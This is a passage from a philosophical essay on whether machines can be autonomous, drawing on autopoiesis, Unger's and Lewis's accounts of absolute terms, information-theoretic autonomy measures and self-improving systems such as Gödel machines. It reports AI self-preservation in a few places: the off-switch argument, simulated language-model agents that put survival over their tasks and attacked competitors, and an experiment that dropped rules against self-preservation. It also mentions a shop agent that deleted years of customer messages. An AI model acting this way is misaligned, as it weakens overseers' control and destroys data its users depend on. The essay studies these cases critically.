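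A cell also differs from a stored program in that it must stay active to last. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, Barandiaran (2003) contrasts living systems, which all have this need, with rocks and atoms, which last without doing anything. He traces norms to this difference, because only a system that could fall apart needs its processes to work properly. A program on a disk is more like a rock, since it would remain unchanged even if the nightly run stopped for a year.

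### Whether an AI has only its programmers' priorities

In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (2018), Dan Bruiger credits organisms with "relative autonomy" because they regulate, maintain, reproduce and define themselves while belonging to a wider ecology. Machines, he says, exist to produce something useful to the people who design them. He therefore concludes that an AI that isn't autopoietic "manifests only the intentionality and priorities of its programmers".

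The word "only" makes this claim too strong. The shop agent deleted ten years of customer messages, which neither the programmer nor the manager wanted. Bruiger could reply that the agent was badly serving their wish for cheaper storage. That reply is harder to make about a language model, which learns from the writing of a vast number of people who had no part in programming it, so the priorities in its output may be theirs. These objections don't affect the weaker claim that the model has no priorities of its own.

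A self-maintaining system can also reflect its designer's priorities. Biotechnology companies, for example, use bacteria that engineers have altered to produce insulin. These bacteria maintain themselves as other bacteria do while making a product the company chose.

Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, observes that people usually contrast fully autonomous general AI with hand-written code, leaving out the "nebulous range of possibilities between". He says the difficult cases are neural networks and self-improving programs, because nobody fully knows what program they are running. He asks at what point such a program could acquire an objective that isn't its programmer's. His own criterion gives little help, since it sorts systems into autopoietic and non-autopoietic. The data centre suggests that self-maintenance comes in degrees, so "a non-autopoietic AI" covers very different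 systems.

Bruiger also argues that a machine that isn't autopoietic has no concept of its own existence, and predicts that it won't protect itself unless people tell it to. This is a reply to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it's switched off.

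Later evidence counts against this. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which language-model agents faced scarce resources. Some put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks, and even attacked competitors. This shows that a system can act to preserve itself without maintaining itself as a cell does, though not that survival matters to it. The agents may have learned the behaviour from human writing.

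### Software with a self-maintaining part

Gabriel and Goldman think software can become more like living systems if engineers build it in two parts. A working part does what the customer wants, such as banking. A self-maintaining part surrounds it and is meant to keep the whole system healthy.

Garbage collection can serve as an early model of self-maintenance. When John McCarthy was designing the programming language Lisp in 1958, he didn't want to clutter an elegant program with instructions for clearing out old data. Lisp's developers kept programs simple by letting old data pile up until memory ran out, then having a separate process reclaim the space.

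Gabriel and Goldman would extend this separation with units they call epimodules, which attach to the components of the working part. Suppose a banking component has a fault that makes it gradually use up memory:

1. The epimodule notices that the component's memory use keeps rising.
2. It makes a fresh copy of the component and transfers any records that the copy needs.
3. It sends new requests to the copy.
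4. It shuts down the old component, along with most of the accumulated damage.

They argue that the two parts need different programming languages. A banking calculation has to be exact, and a small error in its code can stop the whole program. For the self-maintaining part, they want a language in which no program can crash, even if some programs do nothing useful. They compare such a language to the Game of Life, a simulation in which counters appear and disappear on a grid according to fixed rules. A starting pattern may die out or repeat for ever, but no pattern can make the game break down. They admit they have little idea what the language would be like.

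The proposal only partly meets Kant's test, which the paper quotes. Kant wrote that the parts of an organism produce one another, whereas the wheels of a watch exist for the sake of one another but don't produce one another. An epimodule that copies a component produces a part of the system. But the software's developers or users supply the epimodules, and the banking component doesn't help to make them.

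Engineers could reduce this gap by having epimodules copy one another too. A critic could still object that the copying depends on an operating system that the epimodules didn't make. A cell doesn't make the laws of chemistry either, but those laws need no maintenance, while people have to correct an operating system's faults and adapt it to new machines.

Gabriel and Goldman also insist that the self-maintaining part of a system must not harm the working part. The system maintains itself so that the bank's calculations come out right, and the bank decides what "right" means. Their design could therefore make software much less dependent on its operator for repairs without giving it any norms of its own.

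### Does the criterion favour metabolism?

A sceptic may suspect that this approach settles the answer in advance. If we study living things, call their most distinctive feature "autonomy", and then find that computers lack it, we have learned only that computers aren't alive.

Bich and Arnellos write in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that the tradition describes living systems mainly by how they are organised, rather than only by the properties of their components. In principle, then, something made of other materials could qualify. In *Autopoiesis* (1974), Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe illustrated the idea with a computer simulation of a minimal system that meets the conditions for autopoietic organisation.

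It is unclear what the simulation proves. An online *Tutorial* on autopoiesis reserves the word "living" for systems that are autopoietic "in the physical space", which would exclude a simulated cell. The simulated parts may maintain one another at one level of description, but none of them maintains the computer. Someone who thinks autonomy depends only on organisation can call the simulated cell autonomous within its simulated world, but Bruiger would not, because he thinks a simulation has no body.

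Barandiaran's work has moved away from metabolism. His 2003 paper starts from "basic autonomy", in which a system controls the flow of matter and energy that it needs to maintain itself. Nervous systems allow a second kind, behavioural autonomy. Chemical production is too slow to control a large animal's movements, so the nervous system controls them. Metabolism affects the nervous system mainly through signals such as hunger, but behavioural autonomy in this paper still depends on metabolism.

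Barandiaran and Almendros go further, saying that self-production and norms can also arise beyond metabolism, because a person's habits can form a network that sustains itself. A philosopher who writes every day comes to care about writing well, and that makes her write more. This helps explain how the woman in the previous section could reconsider her family's rules, even though doing so has little to do with keeping her cells alive. It also gives machines another route to autonomy, since a robot might develop self-sustaining habits without a metabolism.

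But a habit can sustain itself against a person's wishes, as smoking does in someone who wants to quit. A self-sustaining network of habits is therefore not enough for a person to govern herself through it. One candidate for the missing condition is Frankfurt's idea of desires about one's own desires.

Other critics say the standard is too easy to meet. The philosopher Justin Garson has argued that closure of constraints applies to many simple systems that don't seem to be alive. If so, the criterion can hardly amount to requiring metabolism, but it may also be too broad to identify autonomy. Defenders can add that the system must regulate its own exchanges with its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims toward sugar and a candle flame, which can't seek out more wax, does not.

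### Language models

*From Text to Life* (2024) leniently defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can govern itself. By this definition, agents that improve their behaviour without external rewards have some autonomy, including language models that learn from text they generated themselves. Whether the sorting program has any depends on whether its built-in test counts as external. Training on self-generated text sometimes makes a model worse, the paper notes, so a system can change itself without maintaining itself.

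Barandiaran and Almendros apply their stricter conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems, and conclude that these are not autonomous agents:

- They fail individuality, because people build and maintain them. Once training is over, producing text doesn't even change the model, let alone keep it in existence.
- They fail normativity, because the measure of error used in training comes from outside, and nothing they do puts their existence at risk.
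- They partly meet interactional asymmetry. A prompt sets the model going, but each word it produces influences the next, and added memory and tools let it direct more of what happens.

As evidence that the norms are missing, they say that a model doesn't detect its own mistakes unless someone prompts it to check. This is weak evidence, since they also report that developers now build self-evaluation into models that reason step by step. Their better point is that people supplied the standard the model uses to evaluate itself.

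Masumori and colleagues tried to give language models a stake in their own continued operation. They ran six agents for about twelve weeks in 2026, each with a long-term memory, internet access and a budget. Every use of the underlying model cost money, and an agent that ran out would count as dead. The agents' only assigned task was to keep themselves going.

The agents did some of their own maintenance. Each agent wrote files describing who it was and how it should act, and the system gave it these files each time it woke. One agent, sami, had been waking every five minutes overnight and spending most of its daily budget on going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami rewrote its self-description as a message to "the next self who wakes up". The agents could later change how often they woke.

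People did the rest, including creating accounts, repairing failures and making many of the changes that the agents asked for. They also funded the agents. The starting balance was $600, and no agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, so the researchers provided a basic income of $15 a day from 9 May. Sami did publish a book of its essays, which a stranger bought for $5.

The agents became much more active without prompting during the experiment, but this is poor evidence that they had developed norms of their own. Under the software's original instructions, the agents had no independent goals and must not pursue self-preservation. The researchers removed those instructions and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged by itself, and they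 don't claim that the agents have closure or autopoiesis.

The researchers also invented the threat of death. A starving cell falls apart, and adding sugar afterward can't restore it. An agent with no money stops because of a budget rule, but its files stay on the disk, and the researchers can restart it by changing the rule or adding money to the account.

Higher earnings would remove only part of the difference. Relying on suppliers doesn't disqualify a system, since people buy bread from bakers and cells take in sugar they didn't make. But a body uses bread to build more of itself, including its digestive organs. An agent that earned its $15 a day would spend it on a model and servers that other people maintain.

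## Whether an unreachable ideal makes the words empty

Every system described so far has needed something from outside. If "independent" means completely independent, the word is true of none of them and can't help anyone tell them apart. But perhaps people use it loosely, as they do when they call a bumpy road flat. Philosophers have argued about "flat" since the 1970s, and much of what they said applies to "independent" too.

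### Unger's argument about "flat"

In 1971 Peter Unger published "A Defense of Skepticism", which argues that people know hardly anything. He relies on what he calls absolute terms. Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Peter Unger's "A Defense of Skepticism"*, explains that these apply without qualification, and that Unger defines the basic ones by denying a relative term. A flat surface, for example, is one that is "not at all bumpy". Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, restates the argument roughly as follows:

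1. "Flat" is an absolute term, so nothing can be flatter than something that is flat.
2. Suppose someone calls the pavement flat. She will agree that her desk is flatter.
3. Therefore the pavement is not flat.
4. If she now says that the desk is flat, we can find something flatter than the desk, and so on.
5. Therefore hardly anything is flat.

Unger treats "certain" the same way. He thinks that knowledge requires certainty and that some doubt is always possible, so he concludes that people know hardly anything.

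"Independent" fits his definition well, because it means "not at all dependent". Suppose someone calls the shop's sorting program independent because it runs all night without staff. A copy running on a laptop's battery seems more independent, because it doesn't need the wall socket either. A laptop with a solar panel could run without the socket for even longer. If nothing can be more independent than an independent thing, then neither the shop's program nor the first laptop is independent, and the solar laptop won't qualify either once someone thinks of a more independent machine.

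However, independence can't be measured on a single scale as flatness can. The laptop might have to contact a distant server every night to check its licence, while the shop's computer doesn't. Neither is then more independent overall, and comparing them makes sense only once somebody specifies what they are independent of, as the relational view requires. Specifying this also weakens step 4, because a pocket calculator with no radio or cable is completely independent of the internet while it works, and no other device could be more so. Unger's argument therefore threatens any claim to be independent of everything, but it leaves some narrower claims intact.

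### Which exceptions count

Somebody could still object that the calculator's maker ordered its chips online. Most people would find this irrelevant, but it is hard to say why.

Fred Dretske faced a similar problem about knowledge. In *The Pragmatic Dimension of Knowledge* (1981), he says that knowing a fact, unlike being wealthy, isn't a matter of degree. But he holds that a person who knows something needs to rule out only the relevant alternatives. A woman who sees rain on her window can know that it is raining without checking whether a film crew is spraying the glass. Independence might also be all-or-nothing but require only that a system have no relevant dependences, a standard that ordinary machines could often meet. It would still be difficult to say which dependences are relevant, and Dretske's own suggestions for identifying relevant alternatives were tentative.

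Lewis thinks the standards of precision for words change as people talk. "France is hexagonal" is true enough for many purposes, but not once somebody has denied that Italy is boot-shaped and pointed out the differences. Lewis agrees with Unger that "flat" is an absolute term, but objects that Unger changes the standards partway through the argument. By the standards in force when someone called the pavement flat, its bumps were too small to matter, so the desk was no flatter than the pavement. Mentioning the desk raises the standards, and by the new ones the pavement isn't flat. That doesn't make the earlier remark wrong, just as saying "it is afternoon" doesn't contradict what someone said about the time that morning.

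Suppose the manager tells a new employee that the sorting program is independent, meaning nobody has to sit with it overnight. An engineer replies that it needs electricity. If Lewis is right, the manager can't simply repeat her claim after that, but it was true when she made it.

Lewis also noticed that people raise standards more easily than they lower them, so whoever brings up one more exception seems to win the argument. This may be why discussions of machine autonomy so easily end in agreement that nothing is autonomous. Lewis writes that "it is no fault in a context that we can move out of it," and he sees no reason to think the stricter standard is more correct.

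Lewis's reply works best when the people talking share a purpose. Readers of a brochure for an autonomous lawnmower have never met its author, and they may disagree about whether the owner should expect to empty the grass box. Lewis allows that a borderline sentence may have no determinate truth value if it is true on some reasonable ways of drawing the line and false on others. The brochure's claim that the mower is autonomous could be such a sentence. It wouldn't be empty, because it would still exclude a mower that somebody has to push, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the owner has to empty the grass box.

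Another question is whose circumstances set the standard. In *Cheap Contextualism*, Ludlow reads Lewis's later work as saying that the standards for "know" depend on the speaker's situation, not on that of the person she is talking about. Suppose the mail-order company has a branch in a town with daily power cuts, and a director at head office, where the power never fails, says that the branch's program is independent. Nobody in the room is thinking about electricity, so by the speaker's standards she may be right. Anyone who relies on the program at the branch would disagree, because the power supply is the thing most likely to stop it. For machines, the system's own circumstances seem the better guide. Ludlow also asks whether speakers can stipulate the standards or have no control over them. In engineering they often can. For example, a contract might define "autonomous" as running for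 eight hours without staff or mains power, so that nobody needs to work out what the parties had in mind.

### Whether "independent" is like "flat" or like "tall"

Unger's argument works only if "independent" has an absolute meaning, and that is partly a question about English. Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, study adjectives that allow "more", and they distinguish them by what it takes for the plain adjective to apply:

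- "Tall" and "expensive" are relative. The standard depends on what the speaker is comparing the thing with. The Mars Pathfinder mission was cheap for a space mission but expensive beside other things called Pathfinder, which include mountain bikes.
- "Wet" and "open" are absolute with a minimum standard. A little water is enough to make a table wet.
- "Dry", "closed" and "flat" are absolute with a maximum standard. A table is dry only if there is no water on it.

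The difference is partly due to the scales. "Tall" can't mean "as tall as possible" because height has no upper limit. Dryness does have a limit, and when an adjective's scale has an endpoint, that endpoint is usually the standard for applying the word.

Kennedy and McNally offer two explanations for why people call a theatre empty when a few seats are taken. The statement may be strictly false but close enough to the truth for the occasion. Or people may measure more or less finely, as when a line of 11¾ inches reaches the top of the scale on a ruler marked in half inches, but not on one marked in sixteenths. The second explanation is close to Lewis's.

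They also give tests for telling the kinds apart. The table applies some of these tests to "independent" and "autonomous". The answers depend on how the sentences sound, so other speakers may disagree with some of the answers, especially in the last column.

| Test | "Independent of the network" | "Independent" alone | "Autonomous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does "completely" fit? If so, the scale has a top | Yes | Yes | Yes, and "fully" is common |
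| Can one thing be more so than another "though both are"? If so, the standard isn't the maximum | No | Yes, as with two newspapers | Yes, as with two robots |
| Does "partially" imply that the plain word doesn't apply? If so, the standard is the maximum | Yes | Yes | Probably, as with a partially autonomous car |
| Can a thing be neither this nor its opposite? If so, the word is relative | No, because it then depends on the network | Yes, as with many teenagers | Unclear, because the word has no settled opposite |
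| Does "very" fit? If so, the word is probably relative | Hardly | Yes, as in "a very independent child" | Sometimes, as in "a very autonomous team" |

"Independent of the network" behaves like "dry" applied to a glass. On their own, "independent" and "autonomous" give mixed results. Kennedy and McNally found that "dry" has two uses. A region can be very dry, or drier than another dry region, but a glass can't be either. "Independent" probably has two uses as well. A child is called independent if she manages more by herself than most children her age, even though she still needs food. If people use "autonomous" of robots in this relative way, the ideal of complete independence plays no part in what they mean, and Unger's argument doesn't apply.

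"Fully autonomous" refers to the top of a scale, but the top need not be independence from everything. Kennedy and McNally point out that "completely hot" sounds odd when said of the weather but fine when said of a baby's face, where it means that all of the face is hot. Heat has no obvious maximum, so the limit comes from the size of the face. Similarly, a fully autonomous car may be one that does all the driving itself. Driving consists of a limited number of jobs, so a car could do them all while still depending on its manufacturer and on the road. "Half cooked" is ambiguous in a related way, since it can mean that all the meat is underdone or that half of it is ready. A half-autonomous machine might need some help with every job, or constant help with half of them and none with the rest.

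### Ideals that a system can approach

Some speakers do have an ideal in mind, however, and whether it makes sense depends on what it is. Physicists often describe a plane without friction. No such plane exists, but real surfaces approach it in a way that can be calculated. A puck that starts at 2 metres a second slides about 10 metres if the coefficient of friction is 0.02, and about 20 metres if it is 0.01. The distance doubles each time the friction halves, and with no friction the puck would never stop. The frictionless plane is the limit of this pattern, and it helps to explain how real pucks move.

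The largest whole number is a different kind of ideal. Adding one to any whole number gives a larger one, so the description contradicts itself. A million isn't closer than ten to being the largest number, because no such number exists, but it still makes sense to call a million larger. So if complete independence turned out to be contradictory, "more independent" might still make sense, even though "nearly independent" would be hard to make sense of.

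At least three ideals of complete independence are in circulation, and they differ in this respect.

A system can reach the ideal of independence from an operator, just as it can be independent of the internet. A space probe whose radio receiver has failed can carry on with its program for years, and nobody on Earth can direct or stop it. But a lorry rolling down a hill with no driver is also independent of an operator, so this kind of independence doesn't amount to self-government.

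An isolated system, one with no environment, is a limit in physics, like the frictionless plane. Insulation, shielding and a bigger battery all bring a computer closer to it. Von Foerster's argument shows that an isolated system can't keep gaining physical order, but it doesn't show that the idea of one contradicts itself. Isolation is a strange ideal for autonomy, though. Covering a self-driving car's cameras brings it closer to isolation, but nobody would call it more autonomous. The ideal is also easy to meet by redrawing the system's boundary to include the whole universe, which has no environment and so nothing to be independent of.

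The ideal of a machine with no origin could mean several things. A machine that had always existed would have no origin, which is hard to believe but isn't a contradiction. A machine that came together by accident would have an origin but no designer. Neither would have chosen how it works. People who find a programmed machine disappointing usually want a machine that started at some time and gave itself its first instructions. It would have to carry out instructions before it had any, which is the problem behind Strawson's regress. Such a machine is impossible in the way that a largest number is. We can count how many of its original lines a program has replaced, but a program that has replaced nine-tenths of them isn't nine-tenths of the way to having written the line it started with.

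The claim that no computing system is really independent may be false, true as a matter of engineering, or true as a matter of logic, depending on which ideal of independence the speaker has in mind. The self-creating machine is the only ideal that nothing can even approach.

### Measuring autonomy in bits

People could tell which of two things was hotter long before anyone had heard of absolute zero. Likewise, if someone could measure a system's autonomy without mentioning complete independence, the word "autonomy" would be useful even if no system could be completely independent.

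Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, proposed such a measure. They divide the world into a system and its environment and ask how much the system's own last state helps to predict its next one, for an observer who already knows the environment's past. In symbols,

A = H(next state | environment's past) − H(next state | environment's past and the system's last state)

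H is uncertainty in bits, the quantity von Foerster used in his measure of order, and the vertical bar means "given". A is 0 if the system's own last state adds no information beyond what is in the environment's past.

Suppose two units each have two states, 0 and 1, and each unit's environment is a fair coin tossed at every clock tick. The first unit copies the coin's last result. An observer who knows the coin's past can predict this unit's next state, so knowing the unit's own state removes no uncertainty, and A is 0. The second unit ignores the coin and switches state at every tick. If the observer knows the coin's past but not the unit's starting state, she has one bit of uncertainty about its next state. Knowing its last state removes that uncertainty, so A is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

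The table adds three more units. In each case the observer starts with no idea which state the unit is in.

| What the unit does | Uncertainty given the coin's past | Uncertainty given the unit's last state too | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips at every tick | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never changes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks its next state at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flips only after the coin lands heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |

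The unit that picks at random scores 0, which seems right because randomness isn't self-government. Sanchis counted a random draw as part of what made his program autonomous, but by this measure the draw contributes nothing to its autonomy.

The unit that never changes is a more awkward case. A light switch that nobody touches scores as high as the unit that flips at every tick, and a disk that keeps its contents scores far higher than either because it can store more states. Bertschinger's 2009 research report for the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences describes a close relationship between measured autonomy and memory. Memory is surely useful to a system that governs itself, but a high score doesn't prove that a system governs itself, since Lodwich's rock would score well just by keeping its shape.

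The score also depends on what the observer doesn't know. If she saw the flipping unit start at 0 and counted the ticks, she would have no uncertainty to begin with, and A would be 0.

The last unit in the table shows a problem that Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge. Neither the coin nor the unit's last state helps predict the next state by itself, but together they determine it. If we calculate the coin's contribution in the same way, as the uncertainty it removes for someone who knows the unit's last state, it is also 1 bit. The unit and the coin therefore each seem to contribute 1 bit, although the next state contains only 1 bit in total.

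### When the system affects its environment

The measure works well when the system can't influence its environment. An earlier version of the paper, by Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues, says we should leave the environment's past out of the calculation if the system fully controls its environment. Replacing the coin with a lamp shows why. In one arrangement, the unit flips by itself and the lamp is wired to show the opposite state. In the other, the lamp flips by itself and the unit copies what the lamp showed one tick earlier. Either way, an onlooker sees the unit and the lamp alternate, always in opposite states.

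In both arrangements, we can predict the unit's next state from the lamp's past, so A is 0, which is correct for the copying unit but wrong for the flipping one. If we ignore the lamp and measure only how well the unit's last state predicts its next, we get 1 bit in both arrangements, which is right only for the flipping unit. Watching for longer wouldn't distinguish the two units, but intervening to change the lamp would, because only the copying unit would follow it. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal version of their measure for cases where the system's interaction structure is known.

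Anil Seth takes a similar approach with different mathematics. In Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, one series of measurements "causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other's future. In *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, Seth (2007) calls a system autonomous, or "G-autonomous", if its own past improves predictions of its future beyond what outside variables provide. For example, we could use the number of customers to predict how long the shop's program will take to sort the list. If adding last night's time improves the prediction, the program has some G-autonomy. It probably does, because it usually keeps the routine it had the day before.

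Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, tried the measure on a simulation of predators and prey and presented it as easy to apply. It suits continuous quantities such as time and temperature. Its usual form predicts from a weighted sum of past values, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination of values. The unit that flips only after heads would score 0, because no weighted sum of the coin and the unit's last state predicts the next state better than guessing, although the unit scores a full bit by the other measure. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) later argued for reformulating G-autonomy when they extended Granger's method to groups of variables.

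Both measures give degrees without reference to complete independence, and need only a boundary and a record of what happened on each side of it. But they miss almost all of the designer's influence. The programmer's test is the same every night, and something that never varies can't reduce uncertainty about what happens next. The measures can therefore detect an operator who intervenes from time to time, but not someone who fixed the rules once at the start. They also ignore goals, so Luck and d'Inverno would say that they don't measure autonomy at all.

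In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) tested whether such numbers describe the system or its task. She simulated the evolution of small artificial brains that had to follow a path on which symbols marked left and right turns. In the easiest version, each symbol always meant the same thing. In two harder versions, the meanings changed between trials, so working them out and remembering them helped. She ran 50 simulations of each version, and 97 of the 150 produced an agent that completed every training path.

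The successful agents were wired very differently, but those doing the same task scored almost the same on a version of Bertschinger's measure. Scores were close to 0 in the easiest task and about 1 bit in the harder ones, where the bit was probably the agent's memory of what the symbols meant. Albantakis concluded that the score reflected the task's demands more than how a particular agent worked. A causal version, which she calculated by setting the brains to every possible state, did vary between agents doing the same task. Another measure, of how much an agent's internal parts contributed to its movements, didn't correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy.

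### Evidence that would settle it

If different measures ranked the same systems in the same order, we would have good reason to think that "autonomy" names a single quantity. Albantakis's results are some evidence against this, although her agents were tiny and all performed variations on one task. Boden (2008), in *Autonomy: What is it?*, warned that different clarifications of the concept might be inconsistent. Collier (2002), in *What is Autonomy?*, also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, but in his account it depends on whether a system uses its own information to improve its chances of survival. The untouched light switch would have no autonomy in this sense, despite its full bit.

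Evidence about usage is easier to collect. Kennedy and McNally searched about 100 million words of British English and found "very surprised" 151 times and "much surprised" once, while "much needed" appeared 211 times and "very needed" never. A similar search could show whether engineers write "very autonomous", which would suggest a relative meaning, or mainly "fully" and "partially autonomous", which would suggest a scale with a maximum. It would help to count phrases with "from" or "of" separately, since naming the other party seems to change how "independent" works.

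Another experiment could ask people whether a machine is autonomous, then point out something it depends on and see whether they take back their answer. If they said they had been wrong, that would support Unger. If they said the dependence was beside the point, that would count against him, but less strongly, because people who knowingly speak loosely would say the same. The experiment might therefore never distinguish people who think "autonomous" is strictly false but close enough from those who think it is true by ordinary standards.

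Which of those is right matters less than whether people learn anything from the word "autonomous". Researchers could describe twenty machines to two groups of engineers, asking the first which machines are autonomous and the second which are autonomous from their operators in a particular job. If only the first group disagreed widely, the word would be indefinite on its own but not when completed in this way. Researchers could also ask buyers to predict how often someone will have to step in and help each machine, after telling only half of them which machines the engineers had called autonomous. If those buyers predicted no better than the rest, the critics who call the word empty would have a strong case.

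## What self-optimising software changes and what it leaves fixed

Measures based on prediction miss most of a designer's influence, which is easier to find by reading the software. For each layer of a system, we can ask who set it and whether the system can alter it:

- the score, which is the rule for what counts as better;
- the tests, which are the tasks on which the system earns its score;
- the search procedure, meaning how the system proposes changes and decides which ones to keep;
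- the base model, a large neural network that some systems use to write their changes, together with the data that somebody trained it on;
- the language and its interpreter;
- the hardware and the budget of time, money and attempts.

The sorting program has no base model, and its nightly run can't alter any of the other layers. Other systems can alter much more of themselves.

### How a program can read its own text

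A program that could rewrite all of its own software would need access to its complete text. It can obtain that text without containing a full copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on for ever. This follows from the logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which says, roughly, that for any procedure a computer can carry out on a program's text, there is a program that carries out that procedure on its own text.

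An instruction in English can use the same trick:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it writes out the instruction itself. It contains a copy of only its first half, which the reader writes once without quotation marks and once with them. A program can rebuild its own text in the same way, then count the lines or change one of them.

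*Machine Self-Reference*, a web page on this branch of mathematics, illustrates the idea with a robot that has a transparent front and stands near a mirror. The robot can see its own mechanism in the mirror and copy it onto a board, so it doesn't have to contain the copy. What the robot does with this self-knowledge depends on how somebody built it, so the theorem gives a program access to its own text but no reason to change it.

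A program can usually read its own code by opening the file that contains it. Its state from moment to moment is harder to read. For example, a processor records which instruction comes next, and running the instructions that read this record changes it.

### A machine that must prove its changes worthwhile

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that could rewrite any of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who introduced formulas that refer to themselves. The machine starts with several things that it didn't make:

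- hardware, with a fixed rule for how its state changes at each step;
- a problem solver, which may be quite poor at its task;
- a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites and for proofs that they are useful;
- axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software and whatever is known about the environment;
- a utility function, also among the axioms, which defines the machine's overall goal.

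A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until it stops:

u = expected value of r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the machine's last moment. The machine improves itself as follows:

1. The problem solver works on its task, such as controlling a robot.
2. The proof searcher runs many small programs, each of which can propose a rewrite and build a proof about it.
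3. A checking routine looks for a proof that u is higher if the machine switches to the rewrite at a stated time than if it doesn't.
4. If there is such a proof, and the stated time hasn't passed, the machine runs the rewrite.

If the machine doesn't switch, it goes on searching, so the proof has to compare the rewrite with everything the machine might find later. Suppose the sorting program had 300 nights left and earned one unit of reward for each second it saved. One rewrite would take 60 seconds to install and save 2 seconds a night, for a gain of 300 × 2 − 60 = 540, but it would also delete the proof searcher. If the program waited a night, it would find a rewrite that takes just as long to install and saves 5 seconds a night, for a gain of 299 × 5 − 60 = 1,435. The 2-second rewrite is better than never changing anything but worse than waiting, so if the axioms are true, the program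 can't prove it should switch. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available by its own utility function, assuming the axioms are consistent.

A Gödel machine can rewrite all of its software, including the proof searcher, but it can't alter the parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as those holding the clock and incoming signals. It can replace its utility function, which is part of the software, only by proving that the replacement is better according to the current function. The machine therefore behaves as a rational agent must according to the finality argument, which Totschnig opposes.

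Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine will miss some good rewrites. Gödel proved that any consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic leave some true statements without a proof, and other proofs would take more time or memory than the machine has. People often adopt useful changes without proof. The shop's programmer, for example, can switch to a routine because it was faster on every list she tried. This counts against Schmidhuber's reason for not worrying much about the limit, which was that if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". If the axioms describe the processor wrongly, the machine may also prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

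### Software that assembles itself from parts

A more practical approach lets software choose among parts that people have written. *Losing Control* (Porter and Rodrigues Filho, 2016) describes a web server, built at Lancaster University, that assembles itself while running. Developers supply a pool of small components, most in several versions. For example, a cache stores recently used data for quick access, and its versions differ in what they discard when full.

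The components report how well they are working and what kind of requests are arriving. The learning software tries different assemblies on the live server and records which works best under which conditions. The number of possible assemblies grows quickly, since five components with four versions each can make 4⁵ = 1,024. The choice of assembly can also affect the tests, because a faster assembly gets through more requests, which changes the pattern of traffic.

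In one of their examples, a component might sort on a graphics processor, which is fast until the processor fails. The component would then report extremely slow sorting, and the system would learn to use a version that runs on the ordinary processor, without anyone having written a rule for this failure in advance.

Porter and Rodrigues Filho describe this as giving up human control, and people do give up control over which assembly runs. But people still set the goal, which is to be a web server, and write the components and the learning software. The proposal also includes a way for the system to suggest new components to its developers, which would be unnecessary if it could write its own.

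### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models have let software write its own new parts. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report building a system that replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. They argue that proving a change will help is impossible in practice, because even an extra tool for running tests might confuse an agent that isn't used to it.

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a base model and a program that tells the model what to do and gives it tools. The base model stays the same throughout, while the program changes:

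1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model reads a record of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent makes the improvement in a copy of its own code, producing a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The designers chose the rule for picking parents. Each agent gets a weight, and its chance of selection is proportional to that weight:

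weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks that the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solved half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no children and 0.1 if it has four. An agent that solved a fifth of its tasks and has no children has a weight of about 0.05. The system therefore favours stronger agents but sometimes tries weaker ones, whose descendants may turn out better.

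After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a 50-task sample and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The improvements included tools that edit part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model pick the best.

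Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with something removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change, so the reviser never improves | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The system keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With a reviser that never improved, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so most of the progress didn't depend on the agent getting better at changing itself. Without the archive, which it can't alter, the system gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. The archive therefore made more difference than self-improvement did.

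Even the difference between 39% and 50% may not be entirely due to self-improvement, because the full system also used more computing. One full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without self-improvement or without the archive. The full system's result does seem repeatable, at least on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

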